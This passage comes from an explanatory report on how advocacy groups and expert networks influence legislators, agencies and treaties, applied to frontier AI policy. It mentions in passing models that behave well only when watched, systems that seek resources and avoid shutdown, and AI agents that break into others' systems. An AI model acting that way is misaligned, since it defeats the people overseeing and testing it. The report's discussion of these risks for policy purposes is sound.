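If the group and the lawmaker want the same thing, $\delta$ is zero and talk is enough. The amount the group has to spend doubles when their disagreement doubles.

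To test this, de Figueiredo and Cameron used the lobbying spending reports of firms and unions that lobbied in several of 12 US states. They treated Republicans as the firms' natural allies and Democrats as the unions'. When a state's government went from entirely friendly to entirely hostile, these groups spent about 30% more on lobbying. Another estimation method put the increase at 73%.

That fits the theory, but a simpler explanation is that a hostile government may propose more bills that a group needs to fight, and the group may respond by giving its remaining allies more help. The reports can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers measured how much groups spent and not whom they lobbied.

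*Lobbying and Political Influence in Britain* provides some evidence from outside the United States, testing a similar model on 35 proposals that UK governments made between 2001 and 2007. The behaviour of policymakers and lobbyists depended mainly on how much the policy was likely to harm policymakers, which gave lobbyists strong reasons to give accurate advice or not lobby at all.

### Four experiments with lobbyists

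The most direct evidence on persuasion comes from experiments that Camp and colleagues ran with three lobbyists in two US states between 2016 and 2018. In a southern state's lower house, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues met randomly chosen members in person and briefed each of them on four of 16 bills. A staffer for the legislature's Veterans' Caucus gave the same kind of briefing to other members. The researchers then checked which members cosponsored the bills.

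In a northern state, a private college's lobbyist and later the president of a colleges' association wrote to legislators about education funding and asked them to post their support on Twitter. In 2016 and 2017 every legislator received the request, and some, chosen at random, also received a page of research. In 2018 the legislators who were not chosen received neither.

| Experiment | Information supplied | Public support without it | Public support with it |
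|---|---|---|---|
| South, 2016 | Briefing by the citizen advocate | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| South, 2016 | Briefing by the legislative staffer | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| North, 2016 | Research sheet by email | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| North, 2017 | Research sheet by email and post | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| North, 2018 | Email from the association's president | 0% | 0% |

None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. The southern result is the most informative, because the advocate met 22 of the 24 members assigned to him and cosponsoring is a normal way to support a bill there. After adjusting for differences between the bills, Camp and colleagues estimate that he lowered support by 1.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points either way, so he could have raised it by up to about three points. The northern experiments are weaker evidence because hardly anyone posted, regardless of what they received.

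The staffer's apparent success is less certain. The staffer happened to get a disproportionate share of two popular bills, and adjusting for this reduces the estimated effect from about ten points to four. The margin of error is about six points, so the true effect could be zero. Camp and colleagues conclude that the same information works when a staffer provides it, but this experiment alone can't support that claim.

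They have some support from an earlier experiment in the same legislature, which Adam Zelizer, one of the team, describes in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018). Zelizer had worked for the caucus and briefed about 75 legislators one to one, as he recalls in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. Briefings on randomly chosen bills raised cosponsorship by about five percentage points, making legislators 60% more likely to support a bill publicly. Because both experiments covered the same subject in the same legislature, they are weak evidence that nonpartisan staff would be as persuasive about AI.

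Where a lobbyist meets an official may also matter. *Social Lobbying* (2022), by Christian Grose and three co-authors, reports an experiment in California. A lobbying firm randomly chose which legislators to ask for a meeting in their offices, which to invite to a restaurant, and which to leave alone. The lobbyist asked the legislators or staff who attended to support a policy on social media. According to Camp and colleagues, restaurant lobbying raised legislators' public support by 12 percentage points, while office lobbying had no reliable effect.

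The researchers' summary in Good Authority, *When lobbyists and legislators socialize, lobbyists are more likely to get what they want*, puts the difference at more than 25 points. The smaller figure may cover everyone the firm planned to meet at a restaurant, and the larger one only those who went. Either would be a large effect for one meal. The effect was strongest among legislators who already held views close to the group's, so the lobbyist may mostly have got sympathetic legislators to speak up. A charity in Washington couldn't simply copy the method, because ethics rules generally stop members of Congress and their staff from accepting meals from lobbyists.

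### Which bills move, and who benefits

Counting a bill's supporters is not always enough to predict what will happen to it. In the three states that Butler and Miller studied, lobbying strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda but did not seem to win votes in the committees that considered them. Lobbying was especially strongly linked to a bill's outcome when groups opposed the bill.

Because of the selection problem, this doesn't prove that lobbying made the difference. But opponents probably don't bother fighting bills that are already dying, so the results may understate how much they hurt a bill's chances. For an AI group, whether the committee chair will schedule the bill probably matters more than how many committee members are friendly.

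In *Protection by Covariance*, Serlin and You (2026) use tariffs to test the subsidy model. They reason that if lobbying gives a friendly legislator more capacity, other people in the district should benefit too. An industry might then get higher tariffs simply because it shares districts with industries that lobby heavily.

Foundries are their main example. Between 2008 and 2016 the researchers counted 201 lobbying connections between foundry firms and legislators, compared with more than 10,000 for motor vehicle makers. Yet in 2016 foundries had higher tariffs than two-thirds of industries. Nearly all the legislators whom the foundries' trade association honoured as champions came from districts with many workers in both industries, and the car industry lobbied them heavily. Car makers buy metal castings and want them cheap, so a legislator who only did what car makers wanted would have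 tried to lower foundry tariffs.

Serlin and You found that in US manufacturing from 1989 to 2016, an industry's tariffs rose when it came to share more congressional districts with industries that had a lot to gain from lobbying. A two-standard-deviation increase in this overlap was associated with a rise in tariffs of 17% or 24% of the average, depending on how the researchers measured tariffs. Because companies choose where to build, they also examined redistricting, which can put a foundry and a car plant under the same legislator without either moving. Industries that redistricting placed alongside those with a lot to gain from lobbying gradually received higher tariffs.

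Two findings also suggest that this mechanism is at work. Legislators whom industries lobbied more on trade contacted the US trade agency more often. When one industry's demand for tariff relief led legislators to sponsor more bills for it, they also sponsored more bills for other industries. The second finding fits the staff-hours example, in which the keen ally spent six of the ten donated hours on something else.

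Serlin and You again relied on donations to infer who lobbied whom. They caution that the model suits legislators who represent districts and act fairly independently. Where parties control how members vote, they expect groups to target the party. A charity in London might therefore achieve more by helping an opposition party's technology team than by helping a single backbencher.

### Do the null results refute the subsidy model?

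Camp and colleagues' results are mainly evidence against the view that lobbying works by persuasion. They chose legislators at random, so many of those briefed presumably cared little about the bills, and they recorded legislators' public positions rather than the work they did. The bills were also nearly finished, and Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbyists may have more effect earlier, when a bill's wording is still open.

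But the null results don't support the subsidy model either. Some of the legislators must have been allies, and adding a name to a bill takes little work, so one might have expected the briefings to produce at least a few more cosponsors. The theory could also become impossible to refute if its defenders count every finding of no change in votes as evidence for it, because studies would find the same thing if lobbying achieved nothing.

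The trade results are better evidence for the model because its prediction could easily have been false. Still, they don't show whether a charity's memo will lead to an amendment. Researchers could test that by offering drafting help to a random half of the friendly offices in several state legislatures, then counting amendments, speeches and questions at hearings. If 20% of offices proposed an amendment without help and 50% did with it, a trial of 80 offices would usually detect the difference.

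### Starting without an ally

Many legislators have no settled view on frontier AI, so a new group may have nobody to subsidise. Hall and Deardorff's expectation that lobbyists will leave the uncommitted alone makes sense on an old issue, where most members made up their minds long ago. It may be bad advice on a new one. Suppose ten hours of work has a 5% chance of getting an uncommitted office to spend four more hours a week on AI safety, and the interest lasts for 50 working weeks. The expected return is

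$$0.05 \times 4 \times 50 = 10 \text{ hours},$$

compared with four hours from giving the keen ally a memo. Even a 2% chance of success would match the memo. If the office loses interest after a month, though, the return is less than one hour, and the ally is the better choice.

Ellis and Groll, in *Strategic Legislative Subsidies*, model persuasion and practical help together. The group helps with a reform only when the official is convinced that it is needed and lacks the resources to carry it out alone. So an office that doubts there is a problem needs evidence before draft text is of any use. With a sceptical official, offering both can make each more valuable, because persuasion achieves little if the official then has no time to act.

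The easiest offices to win over are probably those already working on a related issue. A legislator who has spent years on computer security has a reason to care about AI agents that break into other companies' systems, and one who works on chemical weapons may care about what amateurs can learn about them from AI models. An advocacy group can find these legislators by reading their past bills and the questions they asked at hearings. If the group shares a legislator's existing goal, it should offer to help with that goal before asking the legislator to adopt a new one.

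If an office distrusts the group, someone else may be a better messenger. Evidence from the Veterans' Caucus suggests trying nonpartisan staff, perhaps a state legislature's own researchers. According to the Niskanen Center's summary, Zelizer's experiments found that legislators also take cues from their best-informed colleagues and change their positions when those colleagues do. One careful briefing for a member whom others consult could reach more offices than 20 introductory meetings, although the group would have to accept that member's version of the argument.

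### What useful help looks like

A state senator might want AI developers to report serious incidents and have ten days before a committee votes on a suitable technology bill. The senator may have one assistant for the subject, who also covers energy and transport.

The legislative assistant first needs draft text that settles which companies must report, which incidents count as serious, how soon companies must report them and who may read the reports. A five-page paper on why incidents matter doesn't settle these questions. A group can supply a one-page draft with a note explaining each choice, and the legislature's lawyers can then put the draft into proper form. The group should also mark the parts it would give up, because if the chair objects to a 15-day deadline the night before the vote, the assistant will need to know whether the group would accept 30 days.

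The amendment then needs votes. If the group tells the senator that two committee members are undecided and that one of them is worried about small companies, the senator can offer that member an exemption for those companies. If the group's vote count is wrong, the senator may expect to win and force a vote too early, so the group should separate members who have promised support from those who were merely polite.

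At the hearing, the senator may get five minutes with a company's witness. It would be better to ask how many serious incidents the company recorded last year, and how many it reported to anyone outside, than to ask "Do you take safety seriously?", which the witness can answer with a speech. The group can add the likely answers and a follow-up to each, with a source for any fact the senator might quote.

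Opponents will say the rule exposes trade secrets or duplicates federal law. The senator needs a short reply to each objection and a warning about any that are partly right. If reports could reveal security weaknesses, the draft should keep those details confidential. Hall and Deardorff note that lying can ruin a lobbyist, and an ally who repeats a lobbyist's false claim in public has even more reason to be angry than an opponent who hears it.

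The difference between finished work and matched help can guide a group's choice of what to offer. If the senator has already decided to give a speech, writing it mostly frees the assistant to work on energy. If nobody in the office has thought of an amendment, a good draft can also get the assistant to spend time on the issue. A group with few staff should usually put the amendment first, though writing an occasional speech may be worthwhile for the sake of a good relationship.

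An ally's aims never exactly match the group's. A senator may want a bill with their name on it before an election, while the group cares mostly about one definition in the bill. Hall and Deardorff leave this difference out of their model but suggest it as an extension. A group that hides the disagreement risks losing the senator's trust, so it should say early which changes would make it withdraw its support.

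Tax rules also limit how much US charities can spend on lobbying, which generally includes work on specific bills. Technical advice is usually exempt if a legislative committee, rather than a single member, has asked for it in writing, so it is worth asking a friendly committee chair for a written request before starting any lengthy drafting.

Language models can now produce a passable amendment or bill summary in minutes. This probably makes routine drafting less valuable for outside groups to offer, since a lawmaker's staff can get it without their help. Staff still can't easily get a reliable count of how other lawmakers will vote, or the judgment of someone who has tested frontier models and knows which proposed safety test a developer could pass without making its system any safer.

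## Building and using expert agreement

A researcher who has tested frontier models can help a senator with one clause, but a government deciding on a whole policy will usually want to know what researchers in general think. This gives experts who agree with one another an advantage. *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (Haas, 1992) is the standard account of how they use that advantage.

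### What members of an epistemic community share

In Haas's definition, an epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field that matters to policy. Its members share four things:

1. values that give them a reason to act
2. an account of what causes the problem, which tells them what different policies would do
3. tests of validity, meaning their own standards for deciding which claims to believe
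4. a policy aim, which they pursue because they think it will make people better off

Members of an epistemic community need not be natural scientists. Haas treats economists as a whole as a profession, because they share methods but not political goals, but he suggests that a school such as the Keynesians could be an epistemic community.

| Group | What members share | What they do when evidence contradicts them |
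|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | All four of Haas's elements | Revise their advice or withdraw it |
| Profession | Training and methods | Revise their findings, with no joint policy to give up |
| Interest group | A goal, such as profit or a cause | Usually keep campaigning |
| Advocacy coalition | Policy core beliefs, and coordination over years | Defend those beliefs and adjust the details |

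The last column is the hardest test. If a whale species recovered, biologists who opposed hunting because numbers were low would have to reconsider, while environmentalists who think killing whales is wrong would not. A coalition can contain both groups, so a campaign that includes scientists isn't necessarily an epistemic community.

Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, found 638 works that cited Haas's article, but few of them identified a community by all four parts of his definition. Most used "epistemic community" for any group of experts who give advice, so the size of this literature is a poor guide to the strength of its evidence.

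### How advice becomes routine

Haas's explanation starts with uncertainty. An accident or an unusually complex problem can leave officials unsure what is happening, and so unsure what would serve their own interests. If AI agents shut down a country's payment system, a finance minister who doesn't know whether the model or the banks' software was at fault can't judge whether stricter testing would help.

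Officials in this position need interpretation more than raw data. Experts can explain what caused the failure, what each response would probably do, and who would gain or lose. If they add that hospitals run the same software, the minister may now want a rule that covers hospitals too. Before anyone votes, experts can also rule out options they think wouldn't work. This influence differs from the kind Hall and Deardorff describe, in which lobbyists help legislators pursue goals they already have.

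Some experts then take posts in ministries, agencies or international bodies. Once their account of the problem is written into the testing manual and the budget, later officials follow it without anyone persuading them again. Haas and another political scientist, Emanuel Adler, conclude in *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program* (1992) that experts' influence lasts mainly through institutions they help create.

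Haas accepts that officials sometimes consult experts for political reasons. They may want support for a policy they have already chosen, someone to share the blame if it fails, or an excuse to wait. Experts consulted for these reasons can still move policy in a direction the officials didn't plan, but a researcher has to show this in each case.

### How scientists helped to protect the ozone layer

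In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses continued. In May 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported severe seasonal losses of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

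In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Haas draws on more than 35 interviews and the files of the US State Department and the UN Environment Programme. He concludes that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials affected both the timing and the strictness of the rules. The network's most important success was influencing the US government and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, because their decisions changed the choices facing every other government and company.

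Some members of the network had jobs that let them influence policy. A list based on Haas's work, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, includes Molina, Rowland and Farman, as well as Robert Watson of the US space agency NASA and Richard Benedick of the State Department, who led the US negotiating team. In April 1987, scientists met to compare what their models predicted under different levels of control, which gave negotiators a common set of estimates. These estimates depended heavily on assumptions. For example, the projected harm to health was 90% greater if CFC emissions grew by 2.5% a year instead of 1.2%.

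But counting Benedick as a member makes Haas's conclusion easier to reach, because a network that includes the chief US negotiator is almost bound to have influenced the US position. Stronger evidence would show that scientists outside government changed the minds of officials who were not yet in the network.

The main rival explanation is that the treaty suited powerful companies and governments. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that the problem could be solved with technology, which made the companies that could develop substitutes central to the outcome. DuPont endorsed international limits in 1986. It had little reason to invest in more expensive substitutes while its customers could still buy cheap CFCs. The US government also had a strong economic reason to support the treaty, because the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that it would bring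 the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion at a cost of about $21 billion.

But most of those benefits came from preventing skin cancers, and nobody could have estimated them without the atmospheric scientists. The experts helped the United States see where its interests lay, as Haas's theory predicts.

They also changed DuPont's position after the treaty. On 4 March 1988 the company refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. On 15 March a NASA-led panel reported that ozone was already declining over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out production. Its commercial interests can hardly have changed much in three weeks, so the reversal is probably the best single piece of evidence that the science mattered.

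Governments acted before scientists agreed on everything. *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003) reports that the cause of the Antarctic ozone losses was still in dispute when negotiators met in Montreal, and that major changes in scientific understanding followed the 1987 treaty. The case gives advocates good reason to think that partial agreement can be enough when action is cheap, but it is a poor guide to what experts can achieve when action is expensive.

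### The thinkers behind the missile-defence treaty

Adler's case concerns the counterintuitive idea that defending cities against nuclear missiles can make war more likely. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one builds a defence that stops 90% of incoming missiles. If its enemy launched a full attack, 100 missiles would get through. But if the defended country struck first and destroyed 900 missiles on the ground, the enemy could fire back only 100, and ten would get through. In a crisis, the defended country would be tempted to strike first, and its enemy would be tempted to fire before that happened. The enemy could also respond by building more missiles. It would need 1,900 to land 100 after losing 900 in a first strike.

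In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), Adler traces this reasoning to a network of American strategists and scientists. Its members included the economist Thomas Schelling and the engineer Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser. Many had worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, or had advised the White House. In 1960 they set out their ideas in a special issue of the journal *Daedalus*. An enlarged edition of 20,000 copies sold out.

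They also took their case to Soviet scientists, whom they had been meeting since 1957 at the Pugwash conferences on science and world affairs. *Arms Control Physics* (Von Hippel, 1989) describes conversations in 1964 in which American scientists argued that missile defences would not work against a determined adversary. The Soviet leadership was slow to accept this. In 1967 the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin told President Johnson that defensive weapons were moral and offensive ones were not. But in 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites.

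The change in Soviet policy after years of contact fits Adler's account, but Adler also lists other reasons for Soviet leaders to sign, including America's technological lead, a wish for better relations and the money they could save. Politicians in Washington also differed over what the treaty was for. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the treaty's supporters managed to serve disarmament, stability and national advantage at the same time. Support from people with such different aims doesn't show that they all accepted the strategists' theory.

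A case from inside the United States also shows the limits of expert agreement. Herman Kahn, a strategist who favoured missile defence, complained that about 90% of the scientists who spoke publicly on defence opposed such systems. Yet in August 1969 the Senate let a revised missile-defence system go ahead by a single vote.

Most plausibly, the experts supplied the design and political leaders had their own reasons to use it. The historian James Cameron notes that the 1972 agreements fitted Schelling's vision well, but by 1985 Schelling thought arms control had "gone off the tracks". The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

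### When experts are likely to succeed

Both networks started early. The ozone treaty came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper, and the missile-defence treaty came 12 years after the *Daedalus* issue. Both networks had members or close allies in government, and both promoted a policy that at least one powerful country could accept at a reasonable cost.

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, adds the hypothesis that a more cohesive expert community is more likely to have a lot of influence. Cross argues that cohesion comes from professionalism, which researchers can measure by, for example, how members train, how often they meet and which norms they share. The hypothesis is reasonable, because officials who hear the same advice from every expert have less room to choose. But success may also bring a network closer together, so a researcher would need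 to measure cohesion before the policy changed.

Adler's case suggests that experts may need less agreement than this. The arms controllers were several factions that had common ground against their rivals. They could support the same treaty while disagreeing about much else, which is encouraging for a field as divided as AI safety.

A cohesive network can also be wrong. Haas, whose aim is to explain who influences policy, says that an epistemic community's shared knowledge is not necessarily true. Cross warns that experts lose authority with officials if their policy goals come from something other than their expertise. A network that recruits only people who already favour its policies may lose credibility as it becomes more cohesive.

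Publicity can work against experts too. John Ikenberry studied the British and American economists who helped plan the postwar world economy. Haas concludes from that study that agreement among experts could shape policy only in areas away from the main political fight. AI policy was such an area only until about 2022.

### Governments can choose their experts

When experts disagree, a government can often find some who support what it already wants to do. The EU, for example, banned growth hormones for cattle, while the United States allowed them. Dunlop's research found that experts in the two places interpreted the same evidence differently, and each side's experts helped to justify its policy.

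A government can disregard even near-unanimous expert agreement. In 2000 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, appointed an advisory panel that included scientists who denied that HIV causes AIDS, although almost all AIDS researchers accepted that it does. The political scientist Jeremy Youde calls the deniers and their allies a "counter-epistemic community". The government delayed providing drugs against the virus, and researchers at Harvard later estimated that the delay led to more than 330,000 deaths.

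When many governments nominate the members of a standing expert body, it is harder for one government to choose only the experts it likes. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988 to assess climate research.

### Why agreement on climate science didn't settle climate policy

*‘Neutral’ experts?* (Rietig 2014) examines how governments used expert advice in the UN climate negotiations, mainly between 2009 and 2011. It draws on 48 interviews with civil servants and politicians from 26 countries, 46 interviews with experts, and Rietig's observation of the talks.

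By the end of 2010, the negotiating countries had agreed, based on the IPCC's work, that they should limit warming to 2°C. They still disagreed about who should cut emissions, and a country could accept an IPCC report in full without changing its position. Developing countries cited the science to demand deeper cuts from rich countries, which had caused most of the past emissions. Rich countries cited the same science to argue that a treaty had to include the large developing countries, whose emissions were rising quickly.

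Cutting greenhouse gases also looked much more expensive than protecting the ozone layer. In 2000 the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, would cost the United States about $325 billion and bring it only about $12 billion in benefits. Later research has raised estimates of the damage from warming, but American politicians at the time could reasonably doubt that the treaty was in their country's interest. Controls on frontier AI could be similarly hard to agree on if the United States and China each expect to bear most of the cost.

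Rietig's interviews are more encouraging about experts' influence on details. Civil servants valued specialists they had known for years who offered help without being asked. They wanted that help soon after the previous annual summit, while they were still working out their country's position. An EU official said experts had much less influence once national positions and the bloc's joint position were fixed. Poorer countries relied on outside experts most, because their own teams couldn't follow every topic.

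Some experts joined government delegations, where they could propose treaty text directly but also had to defend the government's position when they thought it didn't go far enough. The Meridian Institute, a US organisation that trained negotiators, stayed outside the delegations and still helped draft a declaration on forests in the Congo Basin.

Many civil servants described university researchers as neutral and environmental groups as biased. Politicians made no such distinction and used whatever information supported their aims. The experts were less sure of their own neutrality, and 13 of the 46 also identified with a campaign or interest group. Civil servants may therefore listen more to an AI safety researcher at a university than to one with the same knowledge at a campaign group.

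These interviews can't show that expert advice changed the outcome. Rietig asked officials what they found useful, and officials have good reason to say they rely on neutral science. The sample also leans towards Europe.

### Should scientists recommend a policy?

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes several roles that scientists can take. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice to one preferred policy. An honest broker sets out a wide range of options and their likely effects, so that people with different values can choose. On frontier AI, an advocate might argue for licensing, while a broker would compare licensing with liability, compulsory incident reports and leaving the law unchanged.

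Pielke thinks a democracy needs both roles. He objects to "stealth issue advocacy", in which scientists push a policy while presenting it as something the science requires. Being an honest broker is harder than it sounds, because even a list of options reflects someone's judgment about which are worth considering. Pielke expects a committee with varied members to fill that role better than one person.

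Scientists often fear that recommending a policy will damage their credibility. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in 2017 by showing each of 1,235 Americans one of several statements from a fictional climate scientist. The statements ranged from reporting a finding to calling for a particular policy. Asking for action on climate change, or even for limits on coal power, did not significantly reduce the scientist's credibility, but asking for more nuclear power stations did. The choice of policy seemed to affect credibility more than advocacy in general did.

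Taking sides in an election appears riskier. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president in 2020, and Floyd Jiuyun Zhang later told a random half of about 4,000 Americans about it. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted the journal much less and were less willing to read its articles on COVID-19. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed. Both experiments measured reactions to a single message, and neither tested officials, who may be less forgiving. Rietig's civil servants were wary of experts from campaign groups.

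On this evidence, scientists who want rules for AI can say so without much risk to their standing with the public if they avoid party politics. The risk is greater with ministries, so it makes sense for one body to assess the evidence and others to campaign.

### The International AI Safety Report

AI has a body of this kind. Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About 100 experts worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. A second edition followed in February 2026. The report assesses what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work, but doesn't recommend policies.

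The writers have more freedom than IPCC writers, whose summaries governments approve line by line. This lets them work faster but commits governments to less. The United States took part in the first edition but declined to endorse the second.

The 2025 edition reported that experts disagreed about whether people could lose control of AI, the question that matters most to many advocates. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. A careful summary like this helps an official who wants to know where experts stand, but it is much less useful to an advocate who wants to say that experts have reached a conclusion.

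Bengio also campaigns. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. He signed openly and kept the call for a ban out of the report, so this isn't stealth advocacy. Opponents can still use the statement to question the report's neutrality, but this would be harder if the report had a co-chair known for doubting the larger risks.

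### Is AI safety an epistemic community?

Some people in the field see a resemblance to the arms controllers. An Effective Altruism Forum post that links to Adler's article, and is also titled *The emergence of cooperation*, calls the arms controllers similar in many ways to the effective altruism community. That movement tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and it has supplied many of AI safety's staff and donors. Whether the resemblance holds depends on how well the field fits Haas's four parts.

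**Values.** The field easily meets this test. In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied its web forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They called the field an epistemic community and found that it was built on ideas from effective altruism and the study of human extinction. They also argued that its moral convictions and its claims to knowledge had become hard to separate, which would worry Cross. An official may wonder whether researchers want strict rules because of what they found, or chose the research because they already feared AI.

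**Causal beliefs.** Agreement is weaker here. Most people in the field think that a capable system might pursue goals its developers didn't intend, and that this could become dangerous as systems gain power. Other AI researchers are divided. In a survey of 111 AI experts published in 2025, Severin Field found two broad camps; one saw AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid shutdown. This idea is central to many arguments about AI risk, so some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with it.

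The most famous AI scientists disagree in public about whether AI could cause human extinction. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could cause extinction, and LeCun has dismissed the idea. Haas's definition doesn't require a whole discipline to agree, just as economists don't all have to be Keynesians. But a government that prefers LeCun's view can cite a scientist who won the same prize as Hinton and Bengio.

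**Tests of validity.** Researchers mostly accept controlled experiments on existing models, such as checking whether a model behaves differently when it can tell that someone is testing it. They have no comparable test for claims about systems that don't exist yet. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute reported on an attempt to resolve disagreement over such claims, in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics held discussions for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

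In 2025 the institute also checked some short-term predictions from an earlier forecasting tournament. AI had progressed faster than most participants expected, and the superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, had underestimated its progress more than the AI experts had. But participants' accuracy on these questions was unrelated to how much long-term risk they saw, so the results couldn't settle which side was right about that risk.

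The field agrees more on research priorities than on policy aims. In 2025, more than 100 researchers and officials contributed to the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for AI safety research. On policy, some in the field want a ban on superintelligence, others want testing and reporting rules, and others work at the companies building the most capable models. Support for a halt is weaker among AI researchers generally. In a survey of 475 people, mostly researchers, published in 2025 for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about 70% opposed stopping research on human-level AI until it could be fully controlled.

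The case that AI safety qualifies rests on its narrower technical work. Researchers who test models for dangerous abilities share methods and a clear purpose, and governments have given some of them posts. Paul Christiano, who helped develop a standard way of training models from human feedback, became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. This is the route Haas describes, but such posts can be fragile. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its mission more towards competitiveness.

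The argument for calling the field an advocacy coalition is that its members include donors, campaigners and congressional fellows as well as scientists. Much of its charitable money comes from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), so agreement among its organisations is less independent than their number suggests. Its researchers also collaborate mostly with one another. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller examined 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from major conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one of the two groups.

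The test of what people do when evidence contradicts them has no clear result so far. In January 2024, researchers at RAND reported that the language models then available had not significantly helped teams to plan a biological attack. Advocates kept asking for rules, as an interest group would, but so would experts with good reason to expect later models to be more capable. In May 2025, the AI company Anthropic released a new model with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give such help. The advocates' expectation turned out to be reasonable, but few had said in advance what result would have changed their minds.

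On balance, AI safety looks like an advocacy coalition that contains a smaller epistemic community, mostly people who test models and study how they fail. Advocates can fairly cite that smaller group on whether models can hide what they are doing or help an amateur with a weapon. They should be more careful about saying that "the experts" support a licence or a ban.

Experts may not need to agree on the size of the risk to support the same rule. Suppose a rule would halve the risk of extinction. It would cut the worried group's 20% by ten percentage points, and the sceptics' 0.12% by only 0.06. But with eight billion people alive,

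$$0.0006 \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 4{,}800{,}000,$$

so even on the sceptics' figure the rule would save nearly five million lives on average. A sceptic could still doubt that the rule would halve anything, or think that it would do more harm by delaying useful technology. These are narrower disagreements, and evidence can do more to resolve them.

An outside group could, for example, ask a panel that includes well-known sceptics and people with different funders whether a proposed test would catch a model that behaves well only when someone is watching. The panel should publish what would count as a pass or a failure before it runs the test. California's governor turned to an expert working group after vetoing a major AI safety bill in 2024, so there is some demand for this kind of advice. The group that pays for the panel would have to publish the answer even if it weakened the case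 for its own bill.

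## Influencing agencies that write the rules

If the bill passes, the group still has to influence the agency that carries it out. A statute might require AI developers to report "serious incidents" and leave an agency to decide which incidents count as serious. Companies that lost in Congress can then press for a narrow definition, and they may get one if the law's supporters are no longer involved.

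After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told regulators to restrict banks from trading with their own money. *Why Comment?* (Kinnard 2026) counts 531 different comments to the Securities and Exchange Commission on the resulting draft rule, plus about 65,000 copies of form letters. Some commenters asked for exemptions, such as letting insurance companies invest in hedge funds.

Many professional lobbyists already lobby both the legislature and the executive branch, which includes most agencies. In *Lobbying in comparative contexts*, Newmark and Nownes (2024) surveyed lobbyists in Washington and found that 73% lobbied the legislature and 65% lobbied the executive branch.

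### Meetings, research and technical standards

Several studies that Kinnard reviews found that groups have significant influence while an agency is still drafting a rule. Part of the reason is legal. A court can strike down a final rule that differs from the draft in ways nobody could have foreseen, so officials may reject a good idea because it arrived late.

Companies seem to gain from meeting regulators early. In one study, firms that met the Federal Reserve before it released rules, and also commented on them, saw unusual rises in their share prices, worth tens of billions of dollars in total. These gains were linked mostly to the meetings rather than the comments. But firms with the most at stake may be the most likely to ask for a meeting, so this doesn't prove that the meetings changed the rules.

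A charity without such contacts can answer a "request for information", a list of questions that an agency may publish before it starts drafting. It can also produce research that the agency needs. Meyer, Boxer and colleagues (2026), in *How can academic researchers more effectively contribute to environmental toxicology and health*, advise scientists to look for uncertainties that regulators admit in past decisions and design studies to address them. They warn that the systematic reviews policymakers use often keep only about 5% of the papers they find, because the rest fail criteria that academics often don't know about. Someone who wants an agency to rely on a test of an AI model should therefore first find out how the agency expects researchers to run and report it.

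Groups get another chance to influence a rule when the White House budget office reviews it. Kinnard notes, though, that the effect Haeder and Yackee found at that stage was stronger for wealthy business groups than for public-interest groups.

Governments also leave some details to technical standards, documents in which specialists agree on how to run a test or manage a risk. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows the official European standards for high-risk systems is presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover. The committee that writes a standard can therefore decide much of what the law requires in practice. Large companies can more easily pay staff to sit on these committees for years. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that technical claims about AI safety can also push governments towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. There is little evidence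 on how often outside groups change AI standards, so the case for sending an expert rests on how important the committees' decisions are.

### What agencies do with public comments

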